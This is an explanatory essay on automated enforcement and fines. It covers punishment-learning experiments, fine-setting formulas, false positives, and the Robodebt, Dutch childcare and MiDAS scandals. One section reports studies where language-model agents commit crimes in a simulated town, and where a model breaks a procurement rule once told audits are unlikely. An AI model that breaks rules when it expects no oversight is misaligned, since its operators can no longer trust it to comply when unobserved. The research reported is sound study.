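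After three rounds, the researchers told everyone which planet brought the attacks. Players had to pass a test on the explanation before the last round. A statistical procedure then grouped the players by their choices. Some had avoided that planet from experience alone, others avoided it only after the explanation, and a third group barely changed even then. The researchers call this third group "compulsive" to describe its behaviour, without implying any particular cause. They repeated the experiment twice with changes to the punishment.

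| Players | What differed between players | Learned from experience | Learned once told | Kept clicking the costly planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 | Ship appeared after 0, 1.5 or 3 seconds | 34 (20%) | 92 (55%) | 41 (25%) |
| 143 | 10%, 20% or 40% chance of a ship | 37 (26%) | 60 (42%) | 46 (32%) |
| 94 | 10% chance of losing 40% of points, or 40% chance of losing 10% | 33 (35%) | 39 (41%) | 22 (23%) |

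Only about a quarter of the 404 players worked out the danger for themselves. The others did not value points less or mind losing them less, and they clicked just as energetically. Nearly everyone understood that the bad ship meant an attack, but many did not connect the ship with their own clicks. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021) had introduced the game in *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, and they also traced the insensitivity to people not learning that their own actions led to punishment. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion in rats in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, and ruled out indifference to shocks or an unusually strong appetite for the reward.

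Delays of up to three seconds made no significant difference to the players, but the chance of punishment did. At 40 per cent players avoided the costly planet more than at 20 or 10 per cent, and fewer ended up in the group that ignored the explanation. A higher chance of attack also meant bigger losses, which could have caused the difference by itself. The last experiment removed that problem by giving both groups the same expected loss per click:

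*0.10 × 40% = 0.40 × 10% = 4% of the player's points*

The frequent mild punishment worked better than the rare severe one, although the two should work equally well under Becker's choice rule. The explanation also helped more among people who had been punished often. Frequent punishment is easier to learn from, which gives certainty an advantage over severity that does not depend on people liking risk or fearing arrest.

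These results are partly encouraging for automated enforcement. A notice that states the time, place and rule serves the same purpose as the researchers' explanation, which changed the behaviour of more than half of the players in the first experiment. The chance of punishment in the game never went above 40 per cent, so more people might learn without help if it were 90 per cent. But the players who did not respond to the explanation kept losing points they wanted to keep, and any real system is likely to have people like them, who are fined repeatedly.

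### How far the laboratory results apply to fines

The players in the game are better stand-ins for fined motorists than pigeons are, because losing points resembles losing money, whereas a shock hurts immediately and needs no interpretation. But the players were mostly students in their late teens who played for minutes and had no reason to stay on a planet except the points. Drivers who speed are also influenced by where they are going, their habits and their opinions about the speed limit.

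A pigeon also pecks thousands of times in an experiment and may receive hundreds of shocks, while a careful driver might get two tickets in a decade. The pigeon learns the punishment schedule through repetition, since nobody can explain it. Drivers learn from far fewer events, with the help of letters, signs and conversation. Shock levels such as the 80 and 130 volts therefore can't be converted into fines in pounds.

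The animals also had no way to object to their punishment, whereas people can appeal a fine, complain to the council or vote for someone who promises to end the system. Animal experiments would not have predicted that Fresno's automated fines would end at a council meeting.

The general patterns are more reliable than the quantities. We can reasonably expect people to learn faster from punishment that is frequent and clearly explained, and a lawful alternative to help them change. Studies of animals and of road enforcement both support the finding that old behaviour returns after enforcement ends. The evidence that it returns faster after near-certain punishment than after occasional punishment still comes mainly from animals.

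Occasional punishment can make a behavior more persistent. Linden (1976), in *The effect of intensity and frequency of intermittent punishment in acquisition*, trained rats to run to food and shocked some of them on two, three or four of their six daily trials. When the food stopped, the shocked rats kept running longer than rats that had always been fed and never shocked. They had learned to keep going despite setbacks. Occasional fines could make a committed speeder more persistent in the same way, but Linden's rats were shocked while they were still learning, whereas most speeders get their first fine long after the habit has formed.

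### Sanctions on AI agents

Software agents built on language models can also be punished. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of ten such agents, all running on the same Grok model, that could steal from, threaten and attack one another. Other agents could report a crime, and a proven report led to an immediate sanction. In the study that made reporting easiest, one agent committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. The agent that committed most of the crimes had been instructed to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict.

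The result is weak evidence about whether agents can learn from punishment, because the expected gain from a crime still exceeded the expected loss. A typical crime gained an agent 80 points of influence, and a proven report lost it 210, but victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes. Even with certain proof, the expected sanction was about 0.33 × 210, or 69 points. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when a signed record proved every true report. However, their instructions also told them which system was in force, so they may have been responding to that. The runs were short and used one model, and two of the three researchers had designed the record-keeping protocol they were testing.

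The threat of a sanction affects some AI agents more than others, too. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve models to recommend suppliers under a rule that required certified ones, which cost at least $2,400 more. Google's Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed when the instructions simply stated the rule. When the instructions added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed 34 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B always obeyed in both cases.

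## Setting the penalty when almost every violation is caught

The fine in the supplier test was $2,400, the same as the smallest saving from breaking the rule, so it could deter a purely cost-cutting model only if an audit was close to certain. Lawmakers who expect to catch few offenders can compensate by raising the penalty, but detection may later improve. *Bigger Brother* (Schneier, 2004) reported that Baltimore had bought aerial photographs of the whole city and used software to match them with permit records, and that inspectors were visiting residents who had built rooftop decks without permission. In *Aerial Surveillance to Detect Building Code Violations*, Schneier argued that criminal punishments are severe because wrongdoers are hard to catch, so punishments should be lighter once a machine can find wrongdoers easily.

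Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, points out that lawmakers commonly set one fine for all violations of a type, such as $100 for failing to stop at a stop sign, whatever the harm or the chance of punishment. They may never have adjusted such a fine for low detection, but drivers could still tolerate it because they seldom had to pay it.

### Harm divided by the chance of punishment

Economists have a standard answer to how large a fine should be, which Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace back to Bentham. Let *h* be the harm that a violation does and *f* the fine, with *p* again the probability of punishment. Setting the expected sanction, *pf*, equal to the harm gives

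*pf = h*, so *f = h ÷ p*

On average, a person facing this fine pays an amount equal to the harm they cause, so they gain from breaking the rule only if doing so is worth more to them than the harm it does to others. The table applies the formula to a violation that does $100 of harm. The 65 per cent figure in the table comes from the earlier example of an enforcement chain.

| Chance of punishment | Fine that matches the harm | Expected sanction if the fine stays at $10,000 |
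|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $100 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 65% | $154 | $6,500 |
| 100% | $100 | $10,000 |

If a government has set a fine at a hundred times the harm because it catches only 1 per cent of violations, raising detection to 100 per cent without lowering the fine means charging every offender a hundred times the harm they do.

Punishing people also costs the public money. If each fine costs *k* to issue, a violation that does *h* in harm and is caught with probability *p* costs society *h + pk* on average. Dividing that by *p* gives a fine of *h ÷ p + k*. If the harm is $100 and it costs $20 to review the image and send the notice, the fine at full detection would be $120.

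Polinsky and Shavell give a reason to prefer frequent small fines to Becker's rare, enormous ones even where detection is expensive. Most people would rather lose $100 for certain than face a 1 per cent chance of losing $10,000, so the rare fine burdens offenders with a risk that benefits nobody else.

For offences that only create a risk of harm, *h* is the expected harm, which may be very small. Suppose one speeding trip raises the chance of a $5 million crash by one in a million. The expected harm is $5, so at full detection the fine should be $5 plus the cost of issuing it. These numbers are invented, but they show why the formula's fine for a minor lapse could be far below any current fine.

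The formula treats a fine as a price. On this view, a surgeon who values ten saved minutes at $200 should speed and pay the $5. But many people think of a speed limit as a prohibition, which needs a fine larger than the offender's gain, however small the harm. Craswell explains that an excessive fine might not matter for a rule of this kind, because if people who comply can be sure of paying nothing, any fine large enough to make them comply works equally well. On that reasoning, the old $10,000 fine could stay, because nobody would ever pay it.

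### Overdeterrence and the larger offence

Craswell's condition often fails because people cannot always be sure they are complying. Hartzog, Conti and two colleagues recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the car exceeded the speed limit on hills even with the cruise control set to it. A driver facing a $10,000 fine for each such lapse would drive far below the limit or stay at home. This is overdeterrence, in which sanctions are so heavy that people avoid harmless or useful acts as well as harmful ones.

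Heavy fines for small offences can also encourage large ones. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars and so might as well take $5,000. The thief lacks what Stigler called marginal deterrence, the extra discouragement that comes from a heavier penalty for a worse offence. Similarly, if a driver already owes the maximum fine for going slightly over the limit, the fine does not discourage going much faster.

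Under traditional policing, part of the incentive to commit a smaller offence rather than a larger one comes from the chance of capture, because worse offenders are more likely to be caught. Suppose a patrol stops one in 1,000 drivers who are slightly over the limit and one in 20 who are far over it. Even a flat $100 fine then has an expected cost of 10 cents for the first group and $5 for the second. A camera that catches everyone makes it $100 for both. When detection is nearly certain, the incentive therefore has to come from larger fines for worse offences. In Bogotá, Colombia, the camera fine is the same at every speed, so it does not provide this incentive. Ferro (2026), in *Behavioral responses to fines*, reports that the fine is half the monthly minimum wage.

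Polinsky and Shavell conclude that when one system detects many kinds of violation at the same rate, the fine should rise with the harm. In the model in Mookherjee and Png's *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (1994), expected penalties for minor acts should rise more slowly than the harm does, and some very minor acts should be legal.

### How small fines add up

Near-certain detection reveals how many offences ordinary people commit. A commuter who drives slightly too fast to and from work 230 days a year commits 460 violations. The table shows the commuter's yearly bill under different arrangements, assuming for now that the commuter keeps driving the same way. All the figures are invented.

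| Enforcement | Fines in a year | Each fine | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police catch 1 trip in 1,000 | 0.46 on average | $100 | $46 |
| Cameras catch every trip | 460 | $100 | $46,000 |
| Four cameras on the route each issue a fine | 1,840 | $100 | $184,000 |
| Every trip caught, at most one fine a month | 12 | $100 | $1,200 |
| Every trip caught, fine cut a thousandfold | 460 | $0.10 | $46 |

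Hardly anybody would keep speeding at $46,000 a year, so the amount a commuter ends up owing depends on how soon they learn of the fines. If the first notice takes two weeks to arrive, the commuter has already made 20 illegal trips and owes $2,000. A monthly limit on fines prevents such a debt, but once drivers reach it, further violations are free for the rest of the month, as happened in Fresno. Mailing a notice for a 10-cent fine costs more than the fine brings in, so the authority would have to add such fines to a monthly bill, where they would look much like a toll.

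The total penalty also depends on what counts as one violation. According to *Ideal enforcement*, an online essay about traffic law, a motorist who speeds for two separate 20-minute periods within an hour could have broken the limit once, twice or forty times. Legislators writing for police officers don't need to settle this, because an officer stops a car once. Hartzog, Conti and their colleagues gave the data from their commute to 52 programmers and asked each to write software that issued speeding tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that none of the programmers wanted to drive on roads policed by their own program, except one who would agree if she could exempt herself.

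Non-monetary penalties accumulate too. In Finland, three speeding tickets within a year lead to a driving ban of 6 to 18 weeks. That rule singles out persistent offenders when detection is patchy. If cameras caught every trip, a commuter who speeds both to and from work would qualify for the ban on the second morning.

### What people can pay

Higher fines are harder to collect. In Říčany, Traxler and Dušek found that each 10 per cent increase in the fine reduced on-time payment by 1.2 percentage points. *Fines, Non-Payment, and Revenues* (Traxler and Dušek, 2023), the earlier version of their article, shows that nearly 99 per cent of on-time payments on the 229,000 tickets were for the full amount, so a higher fine led some owners to pay nothing by the deadline, not to pay part. The gap in payment was still about as large after 100 days. An unpaid $40 ticket could grow to between about $65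 and $110.

These fines were modest and the population fairly affluent, and about three quarters of owners paid on time. The same article cites an American trial by Pager and colleagues in which, among people who owed criminal fines and fees and got no relief from them, only 20 per cent paid anything and 5 per cent paid in full. Nobody in Říčany faced twenty tickets at once, so payment would probably fall below the Czech rate if fines piled up.

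A flat fine also takes a larger share of a poor person's income. The Fines and Fees Justice Center, an American group, has argued that camera fines do more financial damage to vulnerable communities and that there is little evidence that fines alone make streets safer (Streetsblog, *Is Automated Enforcement Making U.S. Cities Safer or Just Raising Revenue?*, 2024). Many street safety advocates disagree and point to New York City's speed cameras.

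Finland has tied some fines to income since 1921. A driver up to 20 km/h over the limit pays a fixed €140 to €200. Above that, the police impose a number of "day-fines", usually 10 to 12 just past the threshold. Each is worth

*(Y − 255) ÷ 60 − 3D* euros

where *Y* is net monthly income and *D* the number of dependants. A childless driver with €4,062 a month, the average for the richest quarter in the study described below, pays €635 for ten day-fines. For one with €1,105, the average for the poorest quarter, the formula gives only €142, so the minimum of €200 applies. There is no maximum, and in 2019 the ice hockey player Rasmus Ristolainen received a fine of about €120,000.

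Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, used the jump in fines at 20 km/h to test whether the amount matters. If drivers knew the schedule and responded to it, many would keep just below the threshold, but drivers did not cluster there, even in the richest quarter. Traxler and others had found that drivers did cluster below the steps in Germany, where the steps are stable and the same for everyone. This suggests that marginal deterrence works only when people know the schedule.

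Receiving a fine that was on average €200 higher did affect drivers, cutting the share who committed another traffic offence within six months by 15 per cent, though after a year the difference was no longer statistically significant. The response came from the richest quarter, whose fines rose by about €500 and whose reoffending fell by 4.5 percentage points. In the poorest quarter, fines rose by about €50 and reoffending did not change.

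The size of the fine made little difference in Fresno and Říčany, but the amounts differed by less than $50. A difference of several hundred euros seems to matter more, at least for a while. This suggests that a city with automated enforcement can lower a small fine and lose little deterrence, but it does not show that a 10-cent fine would change anyone's driving.

Kaila also calculated that everyone's fine would have to jump by €215 at the threshold for a flat system to have the same effect on reoffending. The poorest quarter would pay about 40 per cent of a month's net income, up from about 25 per cent now, while the richest would pay much less than they do now. The Australia Institute's *Proportional Speeding Fines* (2024) applied the Finnish model to New South Wales, where the lowest speeding fine is A$181. A driver in the lowest income bracket would pay A$32, and a driver in the highest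 bracket with an average number of dependants would pay A$471.

Income-based fines depart from the harm formula, since a rich driver's speeding is no more dangerous than a poor one's. They make sense if the aim is to stop everyone from speeding rather than to charge for it. They do not stop fines from accumulating, because A$32 on each of 460 trips still comes to A$14,720 a year.

In Bogotá, Ferro compared drivers just above and just below the secret speed at which cameras issue tickets. Tickets reduced later speeding overall, but the effect depended on the value of the vehicle. Owners of more expensive vehicles slowed down and had fewer crashes, while owners of vehicles worth less than the median did not slow down and had more crashes. Ferro suspects that people reject a fine that seems unfairly large and that lower fines would often work better. This is still a hypothesis, because the study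 did not measure whether drivers thought the fine was unfair and had prices for fewer than half of the vehicles.

### Whether lawmakers would lower the penalty

*Ideal Enforcement* (Smith, Michael and Ehsani, 2024) uses traffic law to develop an alternative to enforcing every rule in full. The online essay of the same name defines perfect enforcement as complete and ideal enforcement as socially optimal. Some violations make the road safer, as when a driver crosses a double yellow line to avoid a fallen cyclist. Others happen by design, since authorities set many American speed limits so that 15 per cent of drivers will exceed them. Complete enforcement could also heavily burden people at the margins of society, who may drive unregistered cars from illegal flats to unlawful jobs.

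The essay proposes five principles:

- define the goals of enforcement broadly
- count its costs as well as its benefits, including abstract or uncertain ones
- concentrate on the decisions of regulators and designers
- make good behaviour easy and bad behaviour hard
- reassess as norms, values and technology change

In practice this means more narrow streets and speed cushions, and less reliance on fines. Lawmakers can use the harm formula to set the size of a fine, which the principles do not specify. The commitment to reassess would require them to apply the formula again whenever detection improves.

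Legislators may not lower penalties when detection improves. A writer at Econlib, an economics website, notes that the expected punishment for many widely broken laws has stayed trivial for decades, although legislators could easily have raised it. They may also leave in place penalties that have become too high. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, calls strict laws with limited enforcement "optimal hypocrisy", because the strict text satisfies activists. Lowering a penalty would require legislators to publicly give up that text.

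Governments also have a financial reason not to cut fines. In Říčany, a 10 per cent higher fine brought in almost 9 per cent more revenue, and Chicago collected $272 million from traffic fines in 2018, about 7 per cent of its operating budget. Better detection with unchanged fines would increase revenue at first, and cutting fines would give up some of that increase.

Some penalties should not fall far. Green Foothills, an environmental group in California, replied to Schneier that penalties for environmental violations also reflect the harm done. The formula is consistent with this, since the fine is still *h* when every violation is caught. A penalty that was already below *h ÷ p* may need only a small cut, or none.

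There are precedents for milder automated penalties. Schneier noted that American red-light and speed cameras issued citations without licence points, and Fresno's utilities department asked for its fines to be halved. A separate, lower fine for camera offences also deals with uneven coverage, because a single national fine cannot suit both a road where cameras catch everyone and one that police rarely patrol. But setting the camera fine by the formula requires an estimate of *p*, which Queensland, for example, does not have.

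## False positives: what wrongful punishment does to people and to deterrence

Setting a fine according to the chance that an offender is punished doesn't account for the risk of punishing innocent people. Under traditional policing, most people could ignore this risk because officers rarely looked at them. A camera network checks every passing car, so even a very accurate one can issue thousands of wrongful fines.

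### Why success raises the share of errors

Suppose a system observes 10 million acts in a year, and 1 per cent of them break the rule. It registers 99 per cent of the violations, but it also flags 0.1 per cent of the lawful acts. It therefore catches 99,000 of the 100,000 violations and wrongly flags 9,900 of the 9.9 million lawful acts. If every flag leads to a sanction, the share of sanctions that are wrongful is

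*9,900 ÷ (99,000 + 9,900) = 9.1%*

If enforcement reduces violations to 0.1 per cent of acts, half of all sanctions are wrongful, even though the system's accuracy has not changed.

| Share of acts that break the rule | Violations punished | Lawful acts punished | Wrongful share of sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990,000 | 9,000 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 99,000 | 9,900 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50.2% |
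| 0.01% | 990 | 9,999 | 91.0% |

The number of wrongful sanctions hardly changes from row to row. What shrinks is the number of deserved ones, because there are fewer offenders left to catch. If *v* is the base rate (the share of observed acts that are real violations), *p* the probability that a violation leads to a sanction, and *q* the probability that a lawful act does, the wrongful share is

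*q(1 − v) ÷ [q(1 − v) + pv]*

A trial on a road where many drivers offend will make a system look better than it will a few years later, when fewer drivers offend. To keep the wrongful share of punishments at about 9 per cent while violations fall tenfold, the authority would have to cut the false-positive rate tenfold.

Low base rates are realistic. Queensland issued about one phone or seat-belt fine for every 1,800 assessments its software made in 2024. If offences were really that rare, and software with a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate issued fines without human review, about two thirds of the fines would be wrongful. Queensland avoids this by having people check the flagged images.

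A small false-positive rate also adds up for one person. A commuter who makes 460 lawful trips a year past a camera with a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate has a 37 per cent chance of at least one wrongful flag. That calculation assumes errors are random. Real errors tend to fall repeatedly on the same people, for instance because of a tinted windscreen or a leaking pipe, so most commuters would face a smaller risk and a few would face a far larger one.

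### What errors do to the choice rule

Becker's choice rule assumes that people who comply pay nothing. If a compliant person receives the sanction *s* with probability *q*, complying costs *qs* on average. Breaking the rule brings *b − ps*, as before. Someone who cares only about the average outcome therefore breaks the rule when *b − ps > −qs*, which is the same as

*b > (p − q)s*

A fine deters people only to the extent that they are more likely to be punished if guilty than if innocent. The table uses invented probabilities to show how this changes the deterrent effect of the £200 fine for using a phone at the wheel.

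| Chance of a fine for an offender | Chance of a fine for a compliant driver | Deterrent, (*p − q*) × £200 | Average cost of a lawful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | £180 | £0 |
| 90% | 0.1% | £179.80 | £0.20 |
| 90% | 50% | £80 | £100 |
| 1% | 0.1% | £1.80 | £0.20 |
| 1% | 0.9% | £0.20 | £1.80 |

By this rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent barely weakens deterrence when detection is nearly certain, although the wrongful fines are still unjust. This holds even if half of all fines are wrongful because offending has become rare.

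Errors concentrate on certain people, which the average does not show. If a camera cannot detect a dark seat belt against a dark shirt, it flags a driver in a dark shirt whether or not the belt is on. For that driver *p* equals *q*, so the fine gives no reason to buckle up. Drivers act on what they believe about *q*, as they do with *p*. Someone who hears several neighbours complain of undeserved fines, and believes them, may conclude that driving carefully makes little difference.

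The effect on deterrence also depends on the kind of error. The economist Henrik Lando has argued that mistakes about identity, where the authorities blame the wrong person for a real offence, do not weaken deterrence. This is probably because people risk being blamed for a stranger's offence whether or not they commit one themselves, so that risk does not change whether offending is worthwhile. A misread number plate is an error of this type, while a fine for an empty seat is a mistake about the act. Mistakes about identity still harm the person blamed. *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) reports that a facial recognition system in Detroit wrongly matched Robert Williams to a suspect, and he spent thirty hours in jail before the police noticed the mistake.

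Errors can also discourage people from useful activities. In the second row of the table, every lawful trip costs 20p in expected wrongful fines, which acts as a small tax on driving. The burden is much heavier when people risk large penalties for claiming benefits they are entitled to.

### Experiments on the two kinds of error

The formula implies that letting a guilty person escape and punishing an innocent one weaken deterrence equally. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) tested this with 192 students in Milan. Each student started with €10 and could take €10 from a partner. Students caught stealing kept the money but paid a €10 fine. The researchers varied the chance that a thief would escape the fine and the chance that an honest student would have to pay it, and they told the students both chances.

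The first study had 48 students make every choice in turn. The second had 144 students make one choice each.

| Errors | Stole, first study | Stole, second study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | not tested |
| Half of thieves escape | 81.3% | 75.0% |
| Half of honest students pay the fine | 86.5% | 91.7% |
| A quarter of each | 77.1% | not tested |

Both kinds of error made theft much more common. Fining honest students increased it more, even though the average gain from stealing was €5 in all three conditions with errors. The difference between the two effects was clear in the second study and borderline in the first.

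Rizzolli and Stanca then showed that this gap had little to do with the injustice of the fines. When half of the honest students were fined, a thief was sure to end with €10, while an honest student had an even chance of €10 or nothing. When half of the thieves escaped, an honest student was sure of €10, while a thief had an even chance of €10 or €20. Most people would mind losing their only €10 more than missing a second €10, so the researchers changed the starting amounts. Students who began with nothing stole 94.4 per cent of the time when half of the thieves escaped. Students who began with €20 stole 77.8 per cent of the time when half of the honest were fined. When the stakes were the same, the type of error made no difference to how often students stole.

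Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2016), in *Judicial error and cooperation*, also found equal effects, in a game where an authority punished people who contributed too little to a common pot. Opinion surveys have produced similar results. In an American survey described in the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*, at least half of the respondents thought it equally important to avoid wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, for crimes from drink-driving to rape.

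The size of the effects in Milan is a poor guide to real fines, because the fine there exactly equalled the gain, so any error made theft profitable, and the error rates were very high. A £200 fine for an act worth £5 would still deter at much higher error rates. The more useful result is that wrongful punishment and missed offences weakened deterrence by roughly the same amount. This means an authority can strengthen deterrence while punishing many more innocent people. Suppose it lowers the threshold for flagging an image, which raises the chance of punishing an offender (*p*) from 90 to 95 per cent and the chance of punishing an innocent person (*q*) from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The difference between them grows from 89.9 to 94 percentage points, so deterrence improves. Across 10 million mostly lawful acts, wrongful sanctions rise from about 10,000 to about 100,000. A government that cared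 only about deterrence would make this change, so governments need some other principle to decide how many innocent people they may punish.

### Robodebt

Between about July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid social security benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the system spread the income in tax office records evenly over a period and compared the result with the fortnightly income the person had reported.

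Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The system would assign them A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so they would appear to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia called the flaw obvious, because many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work.

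The burden of proof made the faulty rule worse. The department asked people to explain the difference and charged the debt to anyone who did not give enough information. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA, the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left years before. The government collected by cutting later benefit payments, keeping tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts.

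The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The claims were unlawful because they lacked evidence, so some of these people may have owed something. In 2021, people told the court of financial hardship, anxiety and shame at being branded "welfare cheats", and a mother said that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for a debt he did not owe. In 2026 the court referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

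People who appealed often won, but this did not stop the scheme. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but the department went on using it for everyone else. Engstrom observes that individual appeals generally do little to fix systemic problems.

Correcting the scheme's errors took a decade. It was heavily criticised in public by the end of 2016, but the government persisted until November 2019, when it also faced a class action. A court approved a A$112 million settlement in 2021, on top of refunds. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and QLS Proctor, a legal publication, reported that its commissioner called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Evidence from the inquiry led to a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted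 unlawfully, and to a second settlement, which the court approved in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the compensation at A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each, and the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September that the payments were due before the end of 2026.

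### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the main fault was the penalty. The tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, interpreted the law as requiring parents who made a small mistake to repay the whole year's benefit. A missing document or an unpaid part of the childcare fee could leave a family owing tens of thousands of euros, and the authority treated many of these families as fraudsters. Engstrom puts the number of wrongly accused families at 20,000, and the Dutch authorities later recognised more than 30,000 victims.

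A risk-scoring program helped to choose the victims by picking out applications for officials to check. A foreign nationality raised an applicant's score. The officials did not learn why the program had selected a case. They looked at each file, but under a rule that turned ordinary mistakes into large debts.

In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of parents. Families could appeal, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. The government then promised each wronged family at least €30,000 and resigned the next month.

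### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect unemployment benefit fraud. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' records and treated mismatches as possible fraud. Claimants who sued said it also spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt spread earnings over fortnights.

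MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, and a person who did not answer within about ten days could receive a finding of fraud without any official having looked at the case. Many of the messages went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, and those who never saw the accusation could not use their right to reply. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

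In 2015, Michigan stopped making fraud findings without human involvement. It then reviewed about 22,000 of the automated findings and found that 93 per cent were wrong. In 2022, nine years after the automated system launched, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

None of these failures required advanced AI. Engstrom writes that many such systems, including MiDAS, were hard-coded if-then steps that someone could have printed out and checked. The false-positive arithmetic for cameras doesn't fit these failures well either, because the errors came from rules that were wrong for whole classes of people. Repeating the check, or running it on better computers, would have produced the same result. Three notorious cases also can't show how often automated systems fail, because systems that work don't lead to court judgments. Engstrom complains that critics keep returning to MiDAS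 when they should be studying a wider range of tools.

### Empty seats in Athens and stop signs in Virginia

Newer camera systems also misinterpret images. According to leaked figures that Carscoops reported, AI cameras around Athens generated about 13,000 citations in April and May 2026. Police officers had time to review 5,500 and accepted 400. They rejected 3,800 speeding cases because Greek law did not provide for average-speed measurement, which is a legal problem rather than a software error. The other 1,300 rejections involved phones, seat belts and similar offences. The software mistook dark objects for phones, misread gestures such as changing gear or vaping, and reported unbelted passengers in empty seats. Some drivers received fines because a dark shirt hid the belt.

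The cameras also recorded cars entering a bus or emergency lane but could not detect when the driver was making room for an ambulance or obeying a police officer's hand signal.

The Greek government's figures were much more favourable. It said that the authorities confirmed 2,453 citations between late March and late May, that drivers objected to 420, and that it accepted 52 of the objections, mostly because of medical emergencies. These figures are hard to reconcile with the leaked ones, and Carscoops warns that the leaked figures are unofficial and that Greek media have misread them. The two sets may also measure different things, since the leak covers the software's output and the ministry counted only the citations that remained after officers checked it.

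The 52 successful objections are about 2 per cent of the confirmed citations. This share can understate the error rate, because objecting takes effort. Someone who needs two hours to contest a €30 fine may sensibly pay it even if innocent. If a government lowers its fines because detection has improved, as the harm formula recommends, fewer innocent people will object, and the error rate will appear to fall.

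In Virginia, a law that took effect in July 2026 lets local governments use AI cameras at stop signs and pedestrian crossings. Hawkins (2026), in *Virginia's New AI Traffic Cameras Are Already Frustrating Local Residents*, describes a driver who received several tickets, sent a written statement to Obvio, which makes the cameras, and had three of them cancelled. She still supported slowing drivers down. Obvio's president responded that police must approve every citation before it goes out. If officers did approve these three, either their check missed errors or the company dropped valid tickets. One driver's account is thin evidence about the system as a whole, but she first sought a correction from the supplier rather than a public authority.

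### Human review and its weakness

The usual remedy for false positives is to have a person check each case. In the example with 0.1 per cent violations, the system produces 19,890 flags, about half of them wrong. A reviewer who correctly rejects 90 per cent of the wrong flags leaves 999 wrongful sanctions, about 9 per cent of all sanctions. A reviewer who rejects only half of them leaves 4,995, about a third.

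Reviewers tend to defer to the machine, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report to a US federal agency that advises on administrative procedure, finds the common demand for a "human in the loop" unsatisfactory because the review is not always meaningful. The staff in Queensland and the officers in Athens evidently did not defer much, since they rejected most of what they saw, but their software was wrong too often to be trusted. The danger of deference should grow as the software improves. When 99 flags in 100 are correct, a reviewer who approves everything is nearly always right and rarely learns of the errors.

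An authority can counter this by adding images with known answers to the queue and measuring how many the reviewers get wrong, much as airports project fake weapons into X-ray scans. A second reviewer helps most if they cannot see the first one's decision. Review may cost less than it sounds. At ten seconds an image, the 2.7 million images that Queensland's contractor reviewed in 2024 would take 7,500 hours, about a year's work for four or five people. Disputes are likely to cost far more per case.

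Reviewing individual cases would not have protected the victims of Robodebt or the Dutch tax authority, because the reviewers would have applied the same faulty rule. Catching such errors requires someone with the power to question the rule itself, before launch and again when appeals start to succeed.

### Warnings, appeals and compensation

Sending a warning before the first fine makes a false positive much less harmful to the victim and filters out random errors. If a commuter makes 40 lawful trips a month past a camera with a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate, the chance of at least one flag in a month is about 4 per cent, while the chance of two or more is under 0.1 per cent. Fining people only from the second flag in a month therefore almost eliminates wrongful fines of this kind, and it still catches a habitual offender on the next trip. The drawback is that everyone can commit one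 violation a month without being fined. Waiting for a second flag also doesn't protect people from errors that repeat. A driver whose seat belt never shows up in the picture will get the warning and then the fine, unless the warning includes the picture and an easy way to reply.

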